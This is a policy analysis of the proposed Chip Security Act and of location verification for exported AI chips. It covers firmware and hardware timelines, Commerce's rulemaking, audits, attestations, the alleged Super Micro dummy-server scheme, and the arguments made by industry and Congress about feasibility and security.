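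The program is also too slow for a timed check. One run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by 1 percent, the server's timing could be off by 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km at fiber speed. Without a tight time limit, a remote fingerprint can identify which chip answered but gives little information about where it is.

Recording the fingerprints would take time too. A daily check for five years needs about 1,825 unused seeds. If the manufacturer recorded eight runs for each seed, as in the study, it would spend nearly 12 hours on every chip. Nobody has recorded fingerprints for the chips already in use, so Nvidia or an inspector would have to record them now, while sure of each chip's identity.

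The method strengthens proof of identity, but not yet enough to replace the key in a remote location check. It might work better in an audit, where an inspector standing next to the server already knows where the chip is and could take a few seconds to confirm that it is the right one. Tee and Happel did not test this use, and say more work is needed to show that nobody can produce the right fingerprint without the chip.

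### The second stage and the chip roadmap

Protection against tampering is also the only method that the June House amendment names for study in its second stage. Commerce would have to examine whether such methods work, what they cost, how they affect the chip's performance and whether they create new security holes. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale.

If the president signs the law at the end of 2026, Commerce could finish this assessment as late as the end of 2028 and require an enhanced mechanism as late as the end of 2030. Those two years are roughly one design cycle, but a new circuit takes 27 to 39 months, so designers would have to start before the assessment is finished to have one ready by the end of 2030.

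The table assumes that Nvidia keeps shipping a new generation each October, freezes each design 21 months before it ships, and needs six months to get a small block ready.

| When Nvidia has a complete request | What happens on that date | First chips with the circuit | Compared with the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | The law takes effect | October 2029 | 14 months early |
| July 29, 2027 | Commerce sends its first report to Congress | October 2029 or October 2030 | 2 to 14 months early |
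| December 31, 2027 | Commerce issues the first-stage rule | October 2030 | 2 months early |
| December 31, 2028 | Commerce finishes its first assessment | October 2031 | 9 months late |
| December 31, 2030 | Commerce requires the enhanced mechanism | October 2033 | 33 months late |

Finishing the assessment early would not solve this, because the two-year period starts when the assessment is complete. Commerce could help by telling designers what it is considering before it completes the assessment. The report due in July 2027 must identify directions for future research, which may give designers their first useful hint. For a circuit to ship in October 2030, engineers would need a complete request by about the end of July 2028.

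An add-on security processor would fit the schedule better, and so would a small respin if it could do the job.

Rehman has the opposite worry, that some of the bill's deadlines are so distant that very powerful AI could arrive first. But a shorter second stage would make Commerce rely on chips that designers had already finished, because it would not bring new silicon any sooner.

Older products would be a problem whatever the date. In late 2030 Nvidia would presumably still be exporting chips from 2028 and 2029 that lacked the new circuit. Anyone who wanted to resell a Rubin system abroad would face the same problem. Commerce could accept a different mechanism for older chips, since the text also allows additional mechanisms to be "otherwise implemented".

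### Could Commerce require new hardware?

The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, so a chipmaker could argue that the amendment rules out hardware mandates at both stages.

The wording supports a narrower reading. The clause limits only what the law orders Commerce to do about location checks. In the second stage, Commerce "may" require products to "incorporate" enhanced mechanisms but is not ordered to, and the bill's definition of a chip security mechanism explicitly includes hardware.

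The first-year requirement covers only techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, but the second-stage power has no such limit. Commerce could therefore require a technique in 2030 that was not feasible in 2026.

The hardware clause already has an effect in the first stage, where Commerce "shall" impose a requirement. That weakens an argument a chipmaker might make, that the clause must also have an effect in the second stage or there would be no point in applying it to the whole section. The sponsors' intent gives the chipmaker a better argument. They have included some version of this protection since July 2025, when the second stage was still mandatory, and they presumably wanted to reassure the industry about new hardware.

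Under the amendment's text, Commerce could probably require a tamper sensor, but a requirement for a new location-check circuit would be easier to dispute. Commerce might win that dispute anyway, because the amendment adopts the procedural rules of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempt most export-control decisions from ordinary court review.

### What designers might do before a rule is final

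No chip designer seems to have said publicly how it would prepare for the second stage, so their likely responses have to be inferred.

A designer could leave spare secure memory, a few unused fuses and some extra capacity on a security controller, then use firmware to add a function if Commerce later required it. This would take up a little space on every chip, but it could save the company from waiting for the next chip generation. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar case for research. Because hardware takes so long to change, they want engineers to develop tools early so that governments can decide later whether to use them.

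Nvidia already works this way to some extent. Gu and colleagues think the disagreement about which controller handles attestation probably arose because the function moved between controllers as the design evolved. If so, these controllers are flexible enough to take on new jobs. Reserved capacity would be less useful for tamper detection, because firmware cannot add missing sensors.

Nvidia has also added security hardware with each recent generation. When several Hopper chips work together on a confidential job, the data they send each other is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it among up to eight chips. Rubin extends this to a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat, and Nvidia says the Rubin platform is in full production. Customers wanted these features, but they have less reason to pay for a sensor that reports on them to the US government. Companies that rent chips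 from others might still like to know that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

A designer might therefore wait, at least on tamper sensors. Commerce may never require them, and its first assessment is due three weeks before the January 2029 presidential inauguration, so the decision could fall to officials not yet in office. Waiting could even help a company argue against a requirement, because Commerce has to consider feasibility and a feature that no designer has developed looks less feasible. The risk is that Commerce requires the sensors anyway and the company has no compliant chip to export until 2033.

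*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that BIS first let each responsible company choose its own method of location verification. After a testing period, BIS could mandate the methods that worked best or keep letting companies choose. This would give designers a reason to experiment in the meantime, because a company with a working method would have a better chance of seeing it become the standard.

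Designers could also make separate versions for export. The June amendment exempts chips inside the United States and lets the first-stage requirements vary by region and by company. Nvidia has made special versions for China before, such as the H800, which was an H100 with slower connections between chips.

A separate chip would need its own masks, testing and stock, which seems hard to justify for one small security block. It would be cheaper to make the same silicon for everyone and turn the feature on only for export, or to add tamper protection to the package or board of exported systems. But chips sold to American buyers without the feature would still lack it if they were smuggled abroad.

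## Could the government and the supply chain be ready in time?

Even if every exported chip already had a working location check, the government would still have most of a year's work to do. Officials would have to write the rule and decide what counts as passing. Someone would have to run the landmark servers, and BIS would need to know which chips had gone to which buyers. But the June amendment also lets Commerce accept inspections and company attestations, which require no change to the chip.

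### Writing the rule

BIS can issue a rule very quickly. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that the bureau announced its rule on rented chips on November 16, 2026, and put it into force three days later. Companies already over the new limit have until February 17, 2027. It was an interim final rule, which BIS can put into force without proposing it first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025) was also an interim final rule, and the bureau asked for comments when it issued the rule.

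The June amendment would not allow that shortcut, because it requires Commerce to publish proposed regulations first. If Commerce published the proposal on the last allowed day, it would have 95 days left. A 60-day comment period would leave 35 of those days to read the comments, revise the rule and consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The amendment sets no minimum comment period, so Commerce could allow 30 days, but it also has to consult the public "robustly". Publishing the proposal early would be easier than shortening the comment period.

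The later history of the 2025 rule is less encouraging. The rule relied partly on chip designers and packaging companies that BIS had approved, and each of them had to apply to a review committee. One provision about designers depended on the date April 13, 2026. Four days beforehand, BIS postponed that date by at least eight months in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's daily journal of rules. BIS could do this because it had chosen the date itself, but it could not change a deadline that Congress had written into law.

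### What counts as a pass?

The amendment calls for "reliable verification" and "significant confidence" but doesn't define either numerically. Commerce would have to set the numbers, which would determine how much work each check involves.

Suppose an auditor checks a data center that should hold 10,000 chips by picking serial numbers at random from the list and looking for those chips. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes none of the missing ones is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5 percent are missing, a sample of about 60 will include at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time. If 1 percent are missing, the auditor has to check about 300 chips for the same chance of finding one missing.

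A single 72-chip system, like the one from Gigabyte that turned up in Shanghai, would be 0.72 percent of the total. An auditor who sampled 60 chips would fail to notice that it was missing about two times in three. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing, the auditor would need to check about 400 chips, or count the racks.

Commerce would have to decide whether the rule is meant to catch one missing rack or only large diversions. At Megaspeed, Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of at least 136,000 chips. A random sample of seven chips would probably have been enough to reveal a gap that large, if the list of chips was complete and the auditor could tell a real chip from a fake.

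A timed check also needs a standard. CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but Commerce would still have to decide how many late replies, over how many days, would make a chip fail the check.

### What the budget estimate leaves out

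The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), published on May 1, estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million over 2026–2031. That would pay for the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 a year. They would finish the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. The money would depend on later appropriations.

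That list of tasks does not include inspecting data centers abroad or running landmark servers. A worldwide landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which could use up the whole $12 million in about one to five years. The estimate therefore makes sense only if companies do most of the checking. It also applies to the committee's March text, before the sponsors' June changes.

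The estimate is even less informative about what chipmakers would spend. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires the Congressional Budget Office to report whether a bill would impose large costs on private companies. The office found that the Chip Security Act would stay below the 2026 threshold of $214 million, but it did not count the cost of the chip security mechanisms. It reasoned that an exporter of advanced chips already needs a license and has no presumption of getting one, so a new condition on the license is not a mandate.

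The office counted only one mandate, the duty to answer Commerce's questions, which would fall on companies that make, sell or transfer the chips but do not need a license themselves. It expected these companies to have the information already. Its finding does not depend on how much new firmware would cost Nvidia.

The reasoning also fits some exports better than others. A sale to Malaysia now requires a license, but a sale to a British company may not, and the amendment would apply to both sales. For the British sale, requiring the mechanism looks more like a new duty than a condition on an existing license.

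Ten people would be a small addition, with their pay coming to about half a percent of the $450 million requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027. The harder problem is that BIS is already struggling with its existing checks. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the most workable methods have private companies do much of the work alongside BIS. They also want BIS to build an online platform where companies upload their export documents and software compares them.

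### Who runs the landmark servers?

Avellar and Grunewald would give the job to the chip manufacturers, with BIS periodically asking exporters or users to start a check. This would be the quickest arrangement because Nvidia already has servers for its own software. But it would make Nvidia responsible for collecting evidence against its own customers, and AMD would need its own network or access to Nvidia's.

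The landmark servers have to be trustworthy as well as close by. Someone who controls a landmark can report a false travel time without tampering with the chip or the network. A landmark should therefore not be in a building run by the company it checks. The operator should also compare landmarks with one another regularly to find any that give impossible results.

Commerce could start with the five countries that the November rule singled out. Five servers in each would cost roughly $125,000 to $625,000 a year, based on the estimates for a full network. Renting space for 25 servers should take months at most. Agreeing on who may see the results could take longer, especially where the law restricts sending data abroad.

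Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could supply some of this sooner, but Voltgrid News reports that the company has given no date by which neoclouds outside the United States must start using it.

### Which chip went to which buyer?

A location check is of little use if nobody knows where the chip is supposed to be. That information is split among many companies. Nvidia knows which chips it sold to Gigabyte, Gigabyte knows which servers they went into and who bought those servers, and a reseller may be the only company that knows the final user.

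US export filings would not fill all the gaps, because they cover goods leaving the United States, and many AI servers go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a customer elsewhere in Asia. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, but warn that covering resales between foreign countries would take cooperation that some companies and governments may not give.

BIS does have a model for the data center end of the chain. Under its Data Center Validated End User program, approved operators can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment, but they have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Commerce could extend those requirements to other operators. For new exports, it could require the seller to register each serial number and the buyer to confirm delivery. That would be ordinary database work, and a year is reasonable for a basic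 version. Tracing chips already sold through several resellers would take much longer.

Nvidia also has its own reasons to collect this information. Faisal cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to disclose who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment on the report.

Smaller companies have less leverage and fewer compliance staff. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rule. He supported the rule's aim but did not yet know whether business would slow. Under the Chip Security Act, the same customers might also have to register their chips and arrange audits.

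### After a failed check

Most failed checks will have ordinary explanations, such as a broken server or a new firewall. The rule would have to set how long companies get to resolve these problems before they report a failure. Too short a limit would leave BIS with more reports than it could handle, but too much time would help smugglers, who could fly a server to China in a day.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cheap methods first and expensive ones only when something looks wrong. Commerce might, for example, give an operator three days to restore contact, then order a video inspection within a week, and send someone to the site if the video is unconvincing. Each step needs a deadline and a person responsible for it.

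If the chips are in fact missing, BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company by itself. A criminal case needs an indictment from the Justice Department and usually an extradition. Neither action recovers the chips. Commerce would also have to decide how to treat an exporter that promptly reports its own missing chips. If reporting leads straight to a penalty, companies will have a reason not to look hard for missing chips.

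### Inspections

On-site inspection is the most established way to check where chips are. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, the operator first sends its license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, its delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph what they find and write a report.

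Inspections could begin without new technology, but they would take a lot of people. Suppose the rule covered 300 data centers abroad, and inspecting each one once a year took two people two weeks, including travel and paperwork. That is 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 27 full-time inspectors, not counting follow-up on suspicious results. The ten employees in the budget estimate could inspect about 110 sites a year if they did nothing else.

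Independent auditors could take over most of this, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. It would have to set standards, review applications and prevent auditors from depending too heavily on the companies they inspect. The delay to the 2025 rule is a reason to doubt that BIS could do all this by the end of 2027. In the meantime, exporters could do the audits themselves, as Nvidia already does at some customer sites, and BIS could repeat a sample of them.

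Auditors can avoid travel by inspecting a data center through a video walkthrough, in which an employee carries a camera and the auditor says where to go and which rack to open. The auditor can make an unpredictable request, such as asking the employee to hold up a code, so that a prerecorded video would not work. Such requests may not be enough against real-time video forgery, which is now a serious threat.

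Fixed cameras would be harder to fool. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that prove their identity with a built-in key, each placed where another camera can see it. The cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to watch nuclear material would be ideal, but they are not commercially available. Installing a substitute at every site would be a substantial separate project.

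A more unusual option is for BIS to pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that had been moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai would be hard to return in time. The disruption would be modest, because data centers already replace faulty chips. One US supercomputing center replaces about 9 in every 2,000 a year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake. Sending in chips from the newest systems might also be difficult, since several chips can share one board.

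The IAEA's nuclear inspectors visited only declared sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. Chip auditors have an easier task in one respect, because they can check whether any chips on a known list are missing without having to find a hidden data center, as long as the list is complete and the chips on it are real.

### The alleged dummy servers

In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme was designed to pass an inspection. The real servers had already gone to China, so the alleged conspirators set out repackaged replicas that did not work, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. During the inspection, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

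An inspector who compared the stickers with a list would have found that they matched. A larger sample would not have helped, because every replica could carry the right number. A surprise visit might have helped, because it takes time to set up a room of dummies. Rehman's complaint that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits is therefore serious.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against names sent in advance, examining the labels for tampering and confirming that the equipment runs. For stronger proof, the inspector can request a device attestation from a running chip. The inspector does not need to time the reply, because they are standing next to the server.

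A working server with no genuine AI chip in it could still fool the inspector by relaying the challenge over the internet to the real chip in Shanghai and displaying the answer. To prevent this, the inspector should disconnect the server from all outside networks, then send a fresh random number and check the signature on a separate computer. This would take longer than reading stickers, but it requires no new firmware and would expose the replicas described in the indictment.

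### Written attestations

An attestation is the fastest and cheapest route. A large US cloud company already tracks its chips, because they are worth billions of dollars, and could probably sign an attestation within weeks of seeing the form. BIS would have to review the attestation and the company's evidence that it controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

These companies are also the least likely to divert chips. The small resellers and foreign operators that worry BIS most would usually not qualify, unless Commerce found them reliable. Attestations would therefore cover a large share of exports at little cost and free inspectors to check the riskier ones.

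A chief executive could sign a false statement in good faith if a dishonest employee had changed the company's records. The Super Micro case is a warning of this risk, because the company has its headquarters in California and the people charged include senior insiders. Super Micro itself would not normally qualify to attest for servers it had sold, since it no longer controls them, but companies that do qualify could face the same risk. Commerce could reduce it by asking companies to support their statements with signed replies from the chips.

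The times in this table are rough estimates. The ratings of inspections, video and returns follow Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | Time to get started | Main cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Weeks with existing inspectors; a year or more for a system of accredited auditors | Staff and travel | High, if inspectors test running chips |
| Video walkthrough | One to three months | Auditors' time and a secure video link | Medium; open to staging and forged video |
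| Fixed cameras | Six months or more | Equipment at every site | Medium |
| Random returns | Six months or more | Shipping, spare chips, trained embassy staff | High |
| Company attestation | Weeks | The company's own inventory work | Good for operators with strong internal controls, poor for others |

### Could Commerce manage without a location feature?

Commerce could probably meet a one-year deadline without any location feature on the chip, if the final law keeps the June list of accepted mechanisms. The rule could accept attestations from large US cloud companies and require audits everywhere else, with device attestation where the chips support it.

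The June text lets checks begin after export, so a server shipped in January 2028 might have its first audit that summer, which would give auditors about six more months to prepare. BIS could also test audits earlier by making them a condition of export licenses. It already attaches conditions to chip licenses. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires buyers in China to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Exports to Malaysia and the four other countries have also generally needed licenses since November, so BIS could start requiring audits there in early 2027 and learn what goes wrong.

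It is less certain that such a rule would catch many smugglers. With ten more employees and no accredited auditors, BIS would depend on exporters to inspect their own customers, and with only yearly visits, missing chips could go unnoticed for months. Timed checks would shorten that to days. Commerce would have good reason to add them for the riskiest buyers as soon as the firmware was ready, even if the audits already satisfied the law.

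## What did chipmakers and members of Congress say about feasibility?

The chip industry has publicly called location checks untested and possibly infeasible. Rep. Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could do what the Chip Security Act requires. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require its own location software at neoclouds abroad, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no such technology works.

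Supporters and opponents have often argued about different versions of the legislation. The most detailed published argument about security risks is about the original text of May 2025, which would have required location verification on every exported chip and a study of ways to disable stolen ones. Supporters mostly defend the later drafts, which let companies use audits and attestations instead.

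The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD among others, and some broader technology trade groups oppose the bill. Its supporters outside Congress include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with AI risks), the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, and several companies that would probably gain business from it.

### Does the technology exist?

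The sponsors said in May 2025 that location verification was feasible. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that spring that tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. On S&P Global's podcast *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), Foster proposed that data centers confirm the presence of chips with cryptographic challenges, using technology already in the chips.

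In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). "Untested" is the strongest part of this objection, because nobody has published measurements of data-center AI chips answering timed challenges with their own keys, let alone in thousands of buildings with different networks. "New" is partly true. Engineers have long used signal delays to locate computers, but they have not used them to enforce export controls on AI chips. "Potentially infeasible" is much harder to defend now that Nvidia has built a version of the technology.

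In July 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation cited a prototype on an H100 that a small team of general software engineers had built in a few weeks from ready-made software. The prototype is good evidence that the basic exchange works without a new chip. It is not much evidence that the method would work against an operator trying to defeat it, or on the many kinds of servers that contain Nvidia's chips.

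The foundation also said the method was accurate to a median of about 60 miles (97 km), which was enough to identify the right country almost every time. But half of the errors are larger than the median, and Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so the method could quite often place a chip in Hanoi on the wrong side of the border. A 60-mile error would not matter for a chip in Kuala Lumpur.

Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a group that opposes the bill, argued that operators can easily fake some kinds of location data, and that delay-based methods are complicated and often unreliable for finding a precise position. Both points are fair, but under the June 2026 amendment the only question is whether someone has illegally moved a chip to a destination of concern, and a method too imprecise to identify a building can still be good enough to rule out China.

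The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which it expects to need much more research. It still thinks software would deter large smugglers, because they would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Smugglers would have to repeat an attack on the secret keys for each chip, since the keys differ, but an attack that exploits a mistake in the firmware might work on all of the chips.

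O'Grady's most useful objection is that BIS would need to know a chip's owner and user as well as its location, and a better ping cannot supply that information. A chip in Singapore might belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or to a Chinese shell company that is training a model, and its location would be the same in both cases. The proposed government record of covered chips could supply some of the missing information, and licensing rules for rented computing power deal with some of the rest. Those measures would take administrative work, but no new technology on the chip.

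### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

Foster described Nvidia's private position to MIT Technology Review, which published his account on November 12, 2026. He said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can ...". Nvidia put nothing in writing. It did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment or confirm Foster's description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

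It is unclear what "this" meant in the quotation. By 2026 a company might have been able to satisfy the bill with inspections or written attestations, and Nvidia could have agreed to those without saying anything about firmware. Its representatives seem to have meant more than that, because they were working with Foster on the technical questions. But the quotation includes no deadline and no standard for how well the result would have to resist a dishonest operator.

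Foster also has a stake in the answer because he cosponsored the bill and plans to introduce a stricter one. Any reports that repeat the interview rely on one person's memory of conversations that the other side has not confirmed.

Even so, the account fits what Nvidia has done. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Nvidia had already said that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". It then developed Fleet Intelligence. Foster is probably right that Nvidia's engineers thought basic location verification was possible. The trade association's statement could still be true, because a company can believe that it could build a location check and doubt that a nationwide mandate would work.

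Foster told MIT Technology Review that he had not asked Nvidia why it did not adopt such tools voluntarily. Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds 18 days after the article appeared.

### How much testing is enough?

Technology and semiconductor trade associations wrote in a letter that location verification would need years more review and should first be validated "at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that this was a Catch-22. If the industry won't deploy the technology until it has been tested worldwide, but it can't be tested worldwide without being deployed, the review would never end.

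The associations have a point about scale. Suppose a firmware fault affects only one in 200 combinations of server, network equipment and data-center setup. A trial on 20 combinations would miss it about nine times in ten. Nvidia would discover the fault only after customers had received the update, perhaps when a cluster of expensive chips failed to restart.

But this is a reason to install the firmware in stages, as chipmakers already do with other updates. Nvidia could start with a few hundred chips at friendly customers, move on to one country and then add older chip models. Each stage would test the method on more kinds of equipment and limit the damage from a mistake. A worldwide trial before any use would skip the easiest ways to find problems.

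Nvidia already has some of this experience from Fleet Intelligence. The product's use on more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the AI chips in use, has substantially tested the software that collects data from customers' servers. That use is weaker evidence about timed replies from the chips themselves, because Nvidia has not said whether the chips produce them.

The original 180-day deadline would have been very short for a staged rollout. In early 2025, a chipmaker that had done no earlier work would have had to agree on a method, write the firmware, test it on every covered product and persuade customers to install it in that time. The industry had good grounds to object to that version of the bill.

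Supporters tended to overlook the difference between a prototype and a product. A small team got one exchange working on one type of chip in a few weeks. A product has to keep working when a customer changes the firewall, replaces a broken board or runs an old version of the driver. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that adding location checks to the data that chips already send would take "minimal technical change", which may be true of the code but not of the testing.

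Neither side has published a detailed schedule for a firmware mandate. The industry could have made its case much stronger by publishing one that showed how long each stage would take and which products the mandate could cover. Without one, members of Congress cannot tell an honest request for another six months from an attempt to delay the bill.

### Would a location check make chips less secure?

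Nvidia's best-known statement against building controls into chips is its August 2025 slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

Nvidia also distinguished between hardware and software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company's remark that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Supporters took this as an admission that Nvidia could offer location checks safely. The distinction also explains how Nvidia could oppose built-in controls in August and four months later announce Fleet Intelligence, which is software that the customer installs and runs.

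If users control the software, a smuggler can turn off the location check, and presumably will before moving the server to Shanghai. The check is still useful if someone notices when it stops. Under the June amendment's optional rule on reporting failed checks, the owner could keep control of the software, but stopping the checks would attract attention.

O'Grady also opposes the bill because the location feature could create security risks. Chipmakers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the feature might learn where the chips in military or government systems were. A worse flaw might let the attacker disable them. If the chips ran hospital equipment or safety systems without a proper backup, people could die. Older chips could keep the flaw for years after the rules changed, leaving their owners with another product to protect.

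Some of this applied only to the original text, which called for a study of ways to disable stolen chips. The Senate version gave the Defense Department a role in that study. O'Grady noted that think tanks had also proposed controls going much further than location checks. In January 2024, the RAND Corporation proposed licenses that a chip's user would have to renew, and limits on which other chips the chip could connect to. It was reasonable to worry in 2025 that Congress might start by requiring location checks and later add these controls.

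O'Grady also compares the bill with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and data but gave the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

The researcher, Matt Blaze, had found a way for users to forge the data field that gave the government access, which let them keep the encryption and lock the government out. O'Grady writes instead that the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor. The comparison therefore supports a somewhat different lesson from the one O'Grady draws. For location checks, the closest equivalent would be a smuggler who keeps the chip working but makes it send false answers.

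The Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects the comparison to the Clipper chip. Clipper needed special hardware and a secret algorithm, and its purpose was to read private messages. A ping needs only a software update and reveals roughly where a chip is, but not which model a customer is training or what data the customer is using. The group adds that operators already collect each chip's temperature and power use, and that patterns in power use could reveal when a company trains its models.

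This argument is mostly persuasive, but a location check could be dangerous without being a backdoor. Any code that accepts messages from the internet can contain a mistake, and an AI chip's firmware has access to important parts of the chip. The group says that using the existing attestation system would add no new hardware vulnerabilities, but vulnerabilities in the new firmware are the more likely problem.

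Engineers can reduce the risk by making the feature do very little. The firmware could accept only short challenges of a fixed length, sign them and ignore everything else. It would need no way to change settings or read a customer's work. Nvidia could also have independent researchers check for mistakes before release. These steps wouldn't remove the risk entirely, but they would give attackers much less to exploit than the management software customers already run.

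It is harder to decide whether to turn on the location check for chips inside the United States. Nvidia could leave it off there, which would address much of O'Grady's concern about American military and government systems. Turning it on everywhere would help catch chips that smugglers buy from American sellers, but it would expose more systems to any flaw.

Supporters also overstate the protection in the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the act explicitly forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring one, and Commerce has other powers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, also describes a draft as prohibiting features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process, but adds that the draft's safeguards against exploitable flaws work "in theory".

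The group's answer on privacy is also dated. The group says companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of a problem, but the June amendment would let Commerce keep its own record of each exported chip's location and user. A foreign intelligence service might find that record more valuable than access to any one chip, and Commerce would have to protect it even if it relied on audits and never required a ping.

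### Would customers buy foreign chips instead?

The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven" security features could damage global trust in American chips. O'Grady adds that extra components, power use and processing could slow the chips down. Buyers might then turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones, and US companies would lose sales.

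The concern about performance is minor for a software check. If a chip answered one challenge a day and each exchange took a second, the check would use about 0.001 percent of the chip's time. New hardware for tamper detection could reduce performance more, but the first stage of the June amendment does not depend on such hardware.

Trust is harder to measure. A cloud company in Malaysia might object to regularly giving the US government information about its equipment, even if each ping takes very little time. Its own government might object too. These objections would remain even if the software worked perfectly and had no security flaws.

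The industry's best-known example came on July 31, 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published its slogan against them a few days later.

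The episode shows that a proposal can hurt a product before Congress passes anything. No US law required a location feature in the H20, but the bill gave Chinese officials a reason to question the chip in public. Still, China's reaction is a poor guide to how other customers would react, because its government wants companies to buy domestic chips and had its own reasons to make Nvidia's products look risky. The bill is also meant to keep restricted chips out of China. The reactions of British or Indian buyers would be more useful evidence, but neither side has produced a survey or a list of lost orders.

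Supporters think location checks would increase sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without them, the government must either block exports to countries where smuggling is likely or allow the exports and accept that some chips will end up in China. Reliable checks would let the government approve more sales to honest buyers in those countries.

The November 2026 BIS rule supports the first half of that argument, because honest buyers in Malaysia and the four other countries now face the kind of broad restriction the group had described. It's less clear that location checks would lead BIS to lift the restriction, since the rule is also meant to limit chip rentals, which the checks would not stop.

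Six companies made a similar commercial argument in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, according to NBC News Clone's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, an adapted copy of an NBC News report. The companies called the requirements "technically feasible" and predicted more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets.

One of the six was GeoComply, which sells location checks that companies such as Amazon Prime Video, FanDuel and the BBC use to limit their services to permitted places. Multibeam and Fortaegis also signed. All three would probably gain from stricter verification rules, so their support is not surprising. GeoComply knows a lot about catching people who lie about where they are, but confirming that a gambler is in New Jersey is a different task from verifying that an AI chip has not gone to China.

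The June 28 amendment does not promise the faster approvals that the six companies expected. The sponsors' 2025 drafts offered them, and restoring that offer would give foreign customers a clearer reason to accept the checks.

Nvidia can also use its size to get customers to accept monitoring. By early November 2026, it was requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring program before they could become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A cloud company that wants Nvidia's newest chips may agree to a condition it dislikes because it has no equally good supplier. AMD has less power over its customers, so a rule for every US chipmaker might suit it better than asking for the same concession alone.

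*英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Nvidia had not fully explained which customers the November requirement covers or whether they must add the software to older equipment. It also told readers not to think of Fleet Intelligence as a built-in GPS tracker or a remote off switch. That description is calmer than the regulator's 2025 warning, but an article on a technology page is not evidence of what Chinese officials think.

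### Jensen Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, shortly after returning as Nvidia's chief executive from a brief absence. The committee called the hearing on export controls amid concern about smuggling, and senators also asked about sales to Megaspeed and Huang's relationship with a former executive there. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the hearing's title as "Protecting America's AI Advantage".

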